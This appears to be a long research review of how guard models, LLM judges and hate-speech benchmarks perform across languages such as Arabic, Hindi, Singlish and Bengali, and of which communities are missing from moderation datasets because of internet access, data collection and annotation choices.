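These numbers are a limited guide to guard models in general. The three guard models are made to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, but Sabadin and colleagues tested them on a different task, detecting hate speech. A guard model might reasonably be cautious about a message that quotes a hateful statement, even if the user goes on to condemn it. None of the five systems received a written definition of hate speech, so the test provides little evidence about models that follow a policy. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, and some of its sentences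 may have been in the models' training data, which would make the scores too high.

All three researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Two co-founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third is a senior adviser there. They argue that moderation should judge a message by what it does instead of the words it uses, an approach Tuteliq works on. They disclosed these ties, tested none of the company's products, and released their code and the outputs of the systems they tested. Their experiment supports their criticism of existing systems, but they acknowledge that it doesn't test whether their approach would work better.

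### How large a gap would chance produce?

Sabadin and colleagues also warn that chance alone can produce different error rates across languages, a problem that applies to most comparisons between languages. If a system has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test it on 100 sentences per language, the best and worst measured rates will be about 9.2 percentage points apart on average.

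One can check this with a short calculation. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a normal distribution are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, which here is a little over 9 points. Using 400 sentences per language halves both the standard error and the expected gap, which falls to 4.6 points. Adding languages widens the gap, to 11.1 points for twenty languages with 100 sentences each.

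Some language will always rank last, even if the system treats them all equally. To check whether a gap is real, the researchers shuffled results between languages thousands of times and recorded how large a gap appeared by chance. They kept sentences made from the same template together, because a system tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

For the larger Qwen3Guard, the rate of missed hate differed by 68.6 points between English and romanised Hindi, well above the 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, the largest gap was still 54.9 points, between Arabic and English, compared with 20.1 expected by chance.

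The same test weakens one of the paper's main findings, that PolyGuard's errors of both kinds fall hardest on Arabic. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate there than in any other except Hindi. But the gap between its highest and lowest rates of over-flagging was 12.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. There is good evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less, but not that it over-flags Arabic more than other languages.

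### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

*RabakBench*, a benchmark from Singapore, contains much more local language than HateCheck. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, started with 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole with elements of Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Some came from local web forums, some were forum comments reworded as chatbot requests, and language models wrote others to trick existing moderation systems. GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using example translations that local language professionals had approved.

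Language models also supplied the labels. The team compared six models with six Singlish speakers on 50 texts, checking whether each model agreed with the rest of the human group as well as an individual member did. The three best models then labelled all the texts by vote. Their agreement with the human consensus was fairly high (Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.72), but 50 texts is a small sample for choosing models.

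The table gives F1 scores for six of the 13 systems that Chua and colleagues tested.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
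| gpt-oss-safeguard (20b) | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |

WildGuard's F1 score fell from 78.89% on Singlish to 2.32% on Tamil, which means it caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil texts. This failure isn't surprising, since its training data are mostly English, but a company that tested it only on Singlish would have missed it. Perspective scored low partly because the benchmark also covers self-harm and other misconduct, which fall outside its narrower task.

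The two newest systems did far better, with averages around 82%. This is good evidence that the worst failures in a language can disappear within a year or two. But the F1 scores hide over-flagging, because 76.6% of the texts in the benchmark are harmful. A system that flagged every single text would find all the harmful ones, and 76.6% of its flags would be correct. Its F1 score would be

2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.867, or 86.7%.

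That is slightly higher than any result in the table. The high scores therefore show that the newer systems catch most harm, but not that they understand harmless Singlish. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", a reference to Singapore's trains that Singaporeans may use to express frustration. Most of the systems flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm.

Qwen3Guard did well in Tamil here but failed in romanised Hindi in the HateCheck test. A language model had translated the Tamil texts, so they were probably closer to Qwen3Guard's training data than informal Hindi in Latin letters. The HateCheck comparison also left out hateful sentences with obvious slurs, which are the easiest to catch. So a good score in one Indian language on one kind of text is weak evidence of how a model will do in another language or on another kind of text.

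All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but there don't seem to be any published results for them on these benchmarks.

### Do different judges agree?

A benchmark's results can depend on which LLM it uses as a judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave the same chatbot answers to six judges, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in response to 300 prompts requesting advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as whom to hire, and 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar harms. Google Translate put the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

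The judges answered six yes/no questions about each answer. The table shows how often they agreed on three of these questions in English, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer a refusal? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is the answer safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

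The percentages are much higher than the alphas because one answer is often far more common than the other. If two judges each called 95% of answers safe at random, they would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Alpha corrects for this chance agreement. In all six languages, the six judges agreed on the safety of advice and decisions no more than chance would predict.

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different standards. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give it in a regulated field, while most other judges usually passed it. Either position is defensible, but the choice of judge could turn a good benchmark result into a bad one. A jury of several models wouldn't solve this, because the majority verdict would depend on which models were on it.

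Agreement was better for violence and crime, with alphas for safety between 0.42 in Telugu and 0.61 in French. But agreement on cultural sensitivity for the same prompts was close to zero in every language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini's explanations and found that it used the term in different ways, sometimes to mean that an answer mentioned local details and sometimes to mean that it avoided stereotyping anyone. A designer who wants to measure cultural sensitivity would have to specify which meaning they intend.

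Translation could also change a single judge's verdict. Gemini rated one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but rated the English original safe even though it also lacked one. The study has no human labels, so it can show that judges are inconsistent but not which verdicts are right.

### Do judges agree with people?

*IndicSafe* compared a language model's judgments with people's. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had researchers write 500 English prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and politics in South Asia, and native speakers translated them. Ten language models answered each prompt in 12 languages, and GPT-4o judged the resulting 60,000 answers. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of those answers.

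GPT-4o's agreement with the human annotators was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, nearly as high as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.67). This is probably the best result for LLM judges in any of these studies. Agreement was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and lower for caste and gender discrimination (0.61) and deliberately tricky prompts (0.56).

Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. Chance could explain this gap, so it is weak evidence that the judge is worse in Nepali because the language has fewer resources. The annotators labelled only about 250 answers per language, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for each kappa. Across twelve languages, chance alone would then produce a gap of about 0.13 between the highest and lowest values, slightly more than the 0.12 observed.

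In a separate check of 400 answers, GPT-4o passed 33 harmful answers as safe (8.25%) and flagged 15 harmless ones (3.8%). The missed harms included caste stereotypes and medical misinformation.

Some of the inconsistency the study reports across languages must also come from judge errors. For the same model and prompt, the answers got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take as evidence that the models behave inconsistently. But if a judge mislabels 12% of answers at random, it will get all 12 labels right only 0.88¹², or 22%, of the time, so even a perfectly consistent model would seem inconsistent for most prompts. Real errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

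The definition of "unsafe" could add to it, because factual errors counted as unsafe. The two models with the most unsafe answers, Qwen 1.5 (49.5%) and Mistral 7B (45.5%), were both small and fairly old. Some of their unsafe answers may have been merely wrong, in languages the models handle badly.

### Do Indian models judge more like Indians?

Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, tested whether models developed in India reflect Indian norms better than American models do. They used 100 social media comments, 85 of them ableist, meaning that they demean or discriminate against disabled people. Four American and four Indian models rated the comments from 0 to 10, as did 175 disabled people, 130 in the United States and 45 in India.

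| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Gemini (US) | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 (US) | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude (US) | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama (US) | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

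The American models rated ableist comments more harshly than both disabled Americans and disabled Indians did. Their scores were further from the Americans' than from the Indians', so American norms can't fully explain the difference. Safety training may make these models more likely to rate comments as offensive.

But their reasoning resembled the American participants'. One commenter had attended a charity for the reader's disability and found it "very motivating". Indian participants rated this comment 2.8 on average and saw it as encouraging, while Americans rated it 5.78 and found it infantilising. The American models averaged 6.18, and some called the comment "inspiration porn", disability activists' term for treating disabled people as a source of inspiration for others.

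Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Indian models underrate harm, which is true of the models' toxicity ratings. On ableism, however, the average scores from Nanda and Gajendra almost match those of the Indian participants. Gajendra still differed from the participants on individual comments. It gave fairly high scores to comments that weren't ableist, and its output endorsed a comment that autism isn't a disability, a view that Indian participants strongly rejected. The Indian models' mistakes may have more to do with ability than with culture, since these models were smaller or less capable than most of the American ones, and several were adaptations of Meta's Llama.

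The American models were generally more lenient in Hindi than in English. They gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity rating of 8.32 in English but 3.17 in Hindi. The Indian participants' ratings were about the same in both languages.

Hindi also has formal and informal words for "you". Participants tended to find the informal version of a comment slightly less toxic, since they could imagine a friend saying it, but Llama, Claude and Krutrim rated it as more toxic. Perspective made a similar error with drag queens, also treating familiar language as hostile.

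The results for single comments are uncertain because the study had only 45 participants in India and three to five ratings per comment. Participants who answered in English through a survey platform may also differ from disabled Indians who don't speak English.

The researchers also tried the simplest fix, mentioning India in the prompt, but most models' ratings hardly changed. Nanda's average rating for ableist comments fell from 7.04 to 6.71, even though the Indian participants had rated these comments as more harmful than the Americans had. Saakyan and colleagues had similarly poor results when they asked models to stand in for cultural groups. Naming a country leaves the model to infer what people there find harmful, whereas a written policy could specify, for example, that informal Hindi between friends is not an insult. The audit didn't test such instructions.

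## Who is missing from the data, and what does internet access have to do with it?

Researchers can only test a moderation system on text that somebody has collected and labelled, so even the best system may be untested on the way millions of people talk. Lack of internet access is one reason people are missing from harm datasets, but many people with a good connection are missing too. They may write little in public, use sites that researchers don't collect from, or speak a language that has no benchmark. Even in English, Arabic and Spanish, most authors in hate speech datasets come from a few countries.

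### How small losses add up

Six conditions generally have to hold before the way a person talks can influence a harm benchmark:

1. The person is online.
2. They write there, instead of mostly sending voice messages or watching videos.
3. They post in public, and not only in closed apps such as WhatsApp.
4. Researchers collect text from the site they use.
5. Annotators who understand the text are available.
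6. Somebody turns the labelled text into a benchmark.

The table follows two imaginary populations through these steps. The rates are invented, and each applies only to the people left after the previous step.

| Step | Rate in A | Left in A | Rate in B | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Write | 90% | 81% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Post in public | 50% | 40.5% | 40% | 21% |
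| Posts collected | 60% | 24.3% | 45% | 9.5% |
| Annotators available | 90% | 21.9% | 70% | 6.6% |
| Text enters a benchmark | 80% | 17.5% | 60% | 4.0% |

B's rate is at most a quarter below A's at each step, but people in A end up more than four times as likely to be represented. Giving B the same internet access as A would raise B's final share only from 4.0% to 5.1%.

Real losses are less regular than this. If a language has no benchmark, the last rate is zero, and a faster connection doesn't help people who speak only that language. The people who remain at the end are also likely to be younger, richer and more urban than those who dropped out.

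### Who is online?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves about 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). The regional figures in the table are a year older and come from ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025).

| Group | Share online | Year |
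|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% | 2026 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 2026 |
| Urban residents | 82% | 2026 |
| Rural residents | 63% | 2026 |
| Men | 79% | 2026 |
| Women | 74% | 2026 |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% | 2026 |
| Everyone else | 74% | 2026 |
| Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States | 88–93% | 2025 |
| Asia-Pacific | 77% | 2025 |
| Arab States | 70% | 2025 |
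| Africa | 36% | 2025 |

The income gap in internet access is the largest, at 61 percentage points, but Africa trails Europe and the Americas by almost as much. The urban-rural gap is smaller, but rural residents are still about twice as likely to be offline as urban residents. The gap between men and women is only five points worldwide, though it may be much larger in some countries.

The 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23%, nine points below the new figure. Much of that difference is probably due to revision rather than growth, because ITU revises its earlier estimates as better data arrive.

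People who are online also differ in how much they can use the internet. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide. Mobile broadband use in low-income countries is about 3.4 gigabytes per subscription each month, a sixth of the figure for high-income countries. Someone who has to ration data may read messages from relatives but never join a public argument.

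About nine in ten Africans who don't use mobile internet on a device of their own live within reach of a mobile broadband network. This estimate is based on figures from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, reported in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). Mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own. The GSMA attributes this gap to the cost of devices, limited digital skills, and a lack of relevant local content and services. Local content is lacking partly because the people it would serve are offline, and the lack of it gives them less reason to go online.

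Governments can also cut off people who are normally online, and they tend to do so during conflicts, protests and elections, when hateful posts may be especially dangerous. Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, had almost no internet access for most of the war that began there in November 2020. A dataset of tweets from 2021 in Tigrinya, the region's main language, would consist mostly of posts by people elsewhere, such as emigrants. It could contain a lot of hate about the war and almost nothing from the people living through it, and a count of tweets per language wouldn't show this.

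### Should a benchmark represent people who are offline?

One could argue that a benchmark for online harm should represent only internet users. People who are offline don't read the posts, talk to the chatbots or take part in discussions that others could drive them out of. On this view, a country's low rate of internet access is a problem for its telecoms ministry rather than for benchmark designers.

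This position is reasonable for a test of whether chatbot answers upset their users. It is weaker for hate speech, because people without phones can be attacked by neighbours who have read a rumour on theirs. The user population also changes. According to ITU's revised figures, about 200 million more people were online in 2026 than in 2025, so researchers who use a benchmark for five years will apply it to many people who were offline when it was built.

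How much the choice matters depends on the access rate. Suppose that 60% of a country's internet users consider a certain word a slur, but only 30% of people offline do. If 36% of the population is online, as in Africa, the share of the whole population that objects is

0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 30% = 40.8%.

A survey of internet users would find a clear majority against the word even though most people in the country have no objection to it. With 93% of people online, about 58% of the whole population would object, so the majority view would be the same in both groups. These figures don't determine which population a benchmark should represent, so its designers have to decide and should state their choice.

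### Online, but not in the data

People who mostly speak rather than write are almost absent from safety tests. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 34 consist only of text. MuTox, which covers toxic speech in 30 languages, is the only one of the 27 safety benchmarks that uses audio. Transcribing voice messages would help, but speech recognition is likely to be worse in languages with little recorded speech, and a transcript loses the tone that distinguishes teasing from a threat.

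Closed apps are harder still to study because researchers usually can't see the messages unless a participant shares them. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) brings together public hate speech data in 14 languages, and only the Hindi dataset includes WhatsApp messages. Most of the rest comes from Twitter (now X). Donated messages would cover some of this conversation, but people may be unwilling to donate the worst of what they write to their friends.

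Public posts can also be lost when the datasets that contain them become unavailable. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages and found 143 candidates, of which 75 were available, documented and on topic. Half of the Indonesian datasets they identified and 38% of the Portuguese ones could no longer be obtained. These losses affected some languages that already had few datasets.

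Tweets are particularly easy to lose. For privacy reasons, many researchers publish only tweet IDs, and others then have to download each tweet from the platform. This fails if the author or the platform has deleted the tweet. Hateful tweets are probably deleted more often than harmless ones, so a dataset can become less hateful over time. Twitter also ended free access for researchers in 2023, so even tweets that still exist may now be too expensive for a university in a poor country to collect.

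### Covering a language without covering its speakers

The datasets have become more diverse in language. Of those in the eight languages, all were in English in 2016, but only 39% were in 2023. Arabic, with 12 of the 75 datasets, has grown the most. The results were less encouraging when Tonneau and colleagues looked at where the people who wrote the posts lived.

They worked out locations for English, Arabic and Spanish as follows:

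1. They obtained tweet identification numbers for 19 of the 32 datasets that used Twitter.
2. They asked Twitter for each tweet's coordinates and for the location in its author's profile.
3. If a tweet had coordinates, they took the author's country from those. Otherwise, Google's geocoding service matched the profile location to a country.
4. They left out tweets that gave no usable location.

To check the method, one of the researchers read 50 matched locations per language and found that 92% to 96% were correct. The service sometimes failed on places a person would recognise, such as "Down Under" or a flag emoji.

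They compared the authors' countries with those of Twitter's users, Facebook and Instagram's advertising audience, and all speakers of the language. The table lists the countries that supplied most of the authors and some that were under-represented compared with both the advertising audience and the speakers.

| Language | Tweets located | Share of all posts in the datasets | Most authors from | Under-represented |
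|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Richer countries generally had more than their share of authors in the datasets and poorer countries had less, but the causes differ by language. In English, a country's share of authors closely tracked its share of Twitter users (a correlation of 0.99). Americans were still over-represented compared with Twitter, since a high correlation only means that the two shares rise and fall together. The datasets' makers almost never mentioned a country, so they probably thought of the data simply as English.

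In Arabic, the correlation with Twitter's users was only 0.21, and Jordan dominates mainly because the largest dataset was deliberately sampled from users there. Similarly, a team interested in Chile used Chilean search words to collect Spanish tweets. These choices are sensible for moderating Jordanian or Chilean posts, but they cause problems when a company later pools the datasets and describes the resulting classifier as an Arabic or Spanish one. In the safety benchmark AraSafe, by contrast, roughly two-thirds of contributors are from Egypt.

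A classifier trained on few posts from a country can miss hate speech there and flag harmless posts. The Fulani, an ethnic group in West Africa, are a frequent target of online hate in Nigeria but hardly appear in American or British hate speech, so a classifier trained on the usual English data may miss attacks on them. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador, so a classifier trained on posts from Spain might flag harmless Ecuadorian ones. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. If a dataset doesn't record where a post was written, nobody can tell which meaning the annotators should have applied.

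The annotators' countries are also often unknown. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets that didn't use invented text had annotators from at least some of the places where the posts came from. None of the English ones reported the origins of both the posts and the annotators. They usually named only the crowdwork platform, whose workers may live anywhere. In a well-known collection of English tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela. Tonneau and colleagues don't show that these workers labelled anything wrongly, but a Venezuelan could have labelled a Nigerian's tweet using instructions written by somebody from a third country.

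The difference between languages may be partly because a Syrian annotator often can't follow Moroccan Arabic, so the makers of an Arabic dataset have to think about which annotators will read the text. English speakers can usually follow each other, so it is easy to overlook that they may not understand insults from other English-speaking communities.

The location figures are limited. The English results are based on 8% of the posts, and people who state where they live may differ from those who don't. The analysis also counts a Nigerian in London as British, covers only Twitter, and leaves out mixed-language datasets, some of which come from Nigeria and India. Even so, the English pattern matches where Twitter's users live so closely that better data would probably change the countries' shares more than their ranking.

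Mustafa and Wu also scored 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks as making no provision for dialect or code-switching beyond the standard written language. This count is less certain than it looks, since the two reviewers initially agreed poorly on how to score it (a kappa of 0.21) and had to tighten their definitions. But even under generous scoring, many benchmarks would still test Arabic only in its formal variety, which people rarely use for everyday insults.

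### Scarce data, scarce tests and scarce institutions

Researchers often call a language "low-resource" without saying what it lacks. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of scarcity:

- *Data scarcity* is a lack of text for training models. Researchers usually measure it by a language's share of web text or its number of Wikipedia articles.
- *Evaluation scarcity* is a lack of benchmarks designed for the language.
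- *Institutional scarcity* is a lack of research groups, annotators and community representation for building those benchmarks.

Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, well over twice as many as German, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource because it has relatively little digital text. The label therefore describes how much text is on the web and is a poor guide to how many people a model might affect. Two Bengali benchmarks, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench, appeared in 2026. They help developers find failures in Bengali but don't add much text for training a model.

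A language can also have a fair amount of training text but no safety benchmark. A model may then be fluent in the language while nobody knows how it handles abuse. More web pages wouldn't fix this, but a grant and a few trained annotators might be enough to create a benchmark.

Scarce data can lead systems to flag harmless text as well as miss harmful text. Some systems try to block attempts to trick a model by rejecting any message that a language model predicts poorly. In tests reported with CSRT, a code-switching benchmark, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. The filters cannot distinguish an attack from a language that was rare in the language model's training text.

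Coverage is much better in tests of general ability than in tests of safety:

| Type of benchmark | Reviewed | Centred on low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| General ability | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| All | 37 | 16 (43%) |

Another eight of the 37 include at least one low-resource language but don't focus on such languages, and the remaining 13 include none. A benchmark described as "multilingual" may cover ten languages that all have plenty of data, so developers should check which languages it contains.

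Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from safety evaluation. AfroBench tests general ability in 64 African languages, and AmericasNLI tests reasoning in Indigenous languages of the Americas, so a lack of text or willing speakers can't be the whole explanation. The African research community Masakhane has worked on both ability and safety tests, but Mustafa and Wu note that the two literatures remain largely separate. Money and priorities probably account for much of the difference. Hate speech is also more expensive to label than reading comprehension, because annotators have to read abuse all day and disagree more about the answers.

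The comparison between 26% and 90% slightly overstates the gap. The reviewers were mapping safety evaluation and chose the ten general benchmarks as examples of good methods, so the ten are not a fair sample of all such tests. They also searched mainly major international conferences, preprint servers, and government and industry reports, so they could easily have missed a benchmark published only in Kazakh or Spanish for a local audience. But an international company looking for a test would probably miss that benchmark too.

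### Can data from other languages fill the gap?

Developers who lack labelled text in one language often hope that a model trained on another will work. Bokaei and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with hate speech in 14 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Malay, Persian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. They trained a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on one language at a time and tested each resulting model on all 14. They limited the larger datasets to about 4,500 hateful examples each so that English wouldn't do better just because it had more data.

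Models usually did best when trained on the language they were tested on. Training on another language sometimes came close or did better. For example, models trained on Arabic or Indonesian beat the Persian-trained model on Persian posts. Bokaei and colleagues then tried three mixtures: all the data pooled, equal amounts from each language, and only groups of languages that had helped each other in the first test. The scores are F1, averaged over hateful and non-hateful posts.

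| Tested on | One language | All 14 pooled | Equal amounts of all 14 | Group that transfers well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

Training on all the available data from every language helped English and Spanish but badly hurt the four Asian languages in the table. Using equal amounts from each language hardly helped Malay and left Persian 13 points below its single-language score. The equal mixture contained fewer Bengali examples than the Bengali dataset alone, which may explain part of Bengali's loss. A company that trains one multilingual classifier on all the data it can find could therefore raise its average score while giving Persian and Malay speakers a worse system.

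The selected groups did better. For example, Hindi improved when grouped with Urdu and Bengali, and Persian improved when grouped with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian. The gains across all 14 languages average about 3 points in the paper's table, but 5.6 in its text. They may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the groups using the results of the first test. Two other small models, both from Google's Gemma family, showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

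Linguistic similarity was the best predictor of how well one language helped another (a correlation of 0.46), followed by whether the posts came from the same years (0.35). Neither is enough to choose a source language with confidence. Indonesian, which is unrelated to Persian, produced a score of 79 on Persian posts, while Turkish produced only 58 on Arabic ones. The researchers suspect that shared religious and political themes explain some of the unexpected results, but they inferred this from reading examples and didn't measure it.

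The kind of hate also affected how well models worked across languages. A model trained on Persian detected a French post that wished death on a "filthy race", since the wording was obviously violent. A model trained on Spanish caught crude Chinese insults against feminists but missed a post that tried to discredit women by recalling how the Yang family had ruined an eighth-century emperor's reputation. Training on Korean worked better for such posts. A model trained on Urdu missed some Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained one detected. These are selected examples, but they suggest that models trained on data from another language will miss insults that depend on local history, even if they catch those that are recognisable anywhere.

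The study's results are less encouraging for the languages with the least data. None of its 14 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia or the Indigenous Americas, and even the smallest training set had about 1,000 hateful examples. Researchers could supplement the Malay data with data from Indonesian, a close relative with a much larger dataset, but Quechua, which has millions of speakers in the Andes, has no high-resource relative.

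Transfer also can't remove the need for local evaluation. Bokaei and colleagues needed Persian posts labelled by Persian speakers to find out that Indonesian data help with Persian. In a language without such a test set, a developer can train a model on data from other languages but can't tell whether it would score 79 or 42. A few hundred well-labelled local posts may therefore be more useful as a test than as extra training data.

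### A high score in Bodo

Models are often less safe in languages with less data. Mustafa and Wu cite results from MultiJail, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful answers, in which models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But the relationship varies. They also describe results from HASOC, a competition in which teams build hate speech classifiers for the same data. One analysis covered English, Bengali, Assamese and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with roughly 1.5 million speakers.

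Bodo had the fewest resources of the four, but its best F1 score was the highest, at 0.85 compared with 0.81 for English. Its annotators also agreed with each other much more than the English annotators did (a kappa of 0.633 against 0.366). The organisers partly credit the way the dataset was built. This makes sense, since a classifier can't learn a consistent rule from contradictory labels, and adding more of them may not help much. Similarly, the amount of labelled data had no significant effect on performance in HateDay.

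However, the Bodo posts were also the easiest of the four sets on average. Easy posts raise both the annotators' agreement and the classifier's score, so the high F1 may reflect which posts the team collected more than how well it labelled them. A classifier would also score well on an English set of crude slurs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by matching Bodo and English posts for difficulty and comparing the scores again, or by having new Bodo speakers label everyday posts and checking whether the best classifier's labels still match theirs.

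## What changes when text, labels and harm categories are made locally?

Locally made tests can reveal failures that translated tests don't cover, such as helping with a fraud that depends on South Korea's system of housing deposits. A few thousand locally labelled examples can also greatly reduce missed harm, though they sometimes cause many more false alarms. It is unclear how many more failures local tests find, because there is little evidence comparing them with translated tests of equal difficulty. Some of the best-known local benchmarks are also only partly local, since they contain machine translations, prompts written by a language model, or harm categories from abroad.

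### How local are the existing benchmarks?

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark in their review 0, 1 or 2 on nine aspects of its design. The table shows what earned full marks and the average score for the 27 safety benchmarks.

| Aspect | Full marks for | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Native text | Text that mostly comes from speakers of the language | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Making them a core part of the test | 0.44 |
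| Scarce data | A method for dealing with the scarcity | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Designing for the culture from the start | 0.96 |
| Harm categories | Deriving them locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Involving the community throughout | 0.78 |
| Separate results | A full analysis for each language | 1.44 |
| False alarms | Measuring how often systems reject harmless text | 0.93 |
| Practical use | Use in a live system | 0.78 |

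Most benchmarks report results for each language, but few include mixed-language or informal speech. Only three got full marks for dialect and code-switching, and two, including RabakBench, come from Singapore. The review found no comparable safety benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where people mix languages just as often.

The scores involve a lot of judgement. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks and Wu independently rescored 12. Their scores matched 51% of the time and were at most one point apart 92% of the time, but two people choosing 0, 1 or 2 at random would be that close 78% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.43, which is moderate agreement. The two agreed well on harm categories (0.71) but poorly on native text (0.21), so the low score for local categories is more reliable than the score for native text.

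Mustafa and Wu also describe three common designs and give eleven benchmarks as examples. The next table averages their scores for these examples. Each column is the sum of the scores for three of the nine aspects, so the maximum is 6.

| Design | Examples | Language | Culture | Reporting and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers supply the text | AfriHate, AraSafe, BengaliMoralBench, SGToxicGuard | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
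| People adapt translations or combine them with local text | RTP-LX, RabakBench, IndoSafety, LinguaSafe | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Models translate or generate the text | CultureGuard, DuoGuard, Lingua-SafetyBench | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

The mixed design looks best overall, but benchmarks earn these points for how they were built, not for how well they predict harm. Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that nobody has shown better design leads to better moderation. The only benchmark they found that a company had used in production, S-Eval, scored just 1 out of 2 for its harm categories.

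### Text from local speakers

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected about 90,000 tweets in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*. Twitter's search tool recognised only two of the languages, so the team searched for particular words. Native speakers suggested hateful and controversial terms, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. In Hausa, the first searches mostly found harmless tweets, because many of the words were insulting only in some regions. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a single list of Nigerian slurs can be wrong for part of the country.

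Searching for abuse also produces an unusual mix of text. Native speakers collected the tweets in Twi, a Ghanaian language, by hand, partly from public figures who often post abuse. Only 180 of the 3,901 tweets are neutral. A model trained on all 15 languages reached an F1 score of 91% on abusive Twi tweets but only 40% on neutral ones. A Ghanaian site that used this model could expect it to wrongly flag many neutral posts.

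For other languages, the dataset has too few hateful tweets, with only 150 in Yorùbá and 147 in Zulu. Every test set contains at least 100 examples of each class, which leaves at most about 50 for training. A model trained only on Yorùbá got an F1 of 7% on hateful tweets, while GPT-4o got 53% after seeing 20 examples. But a model trained only on Zulu reached 69% with a similarly small number of hateful tweets, so the shortage can't fully explain the low Yorùbá score.

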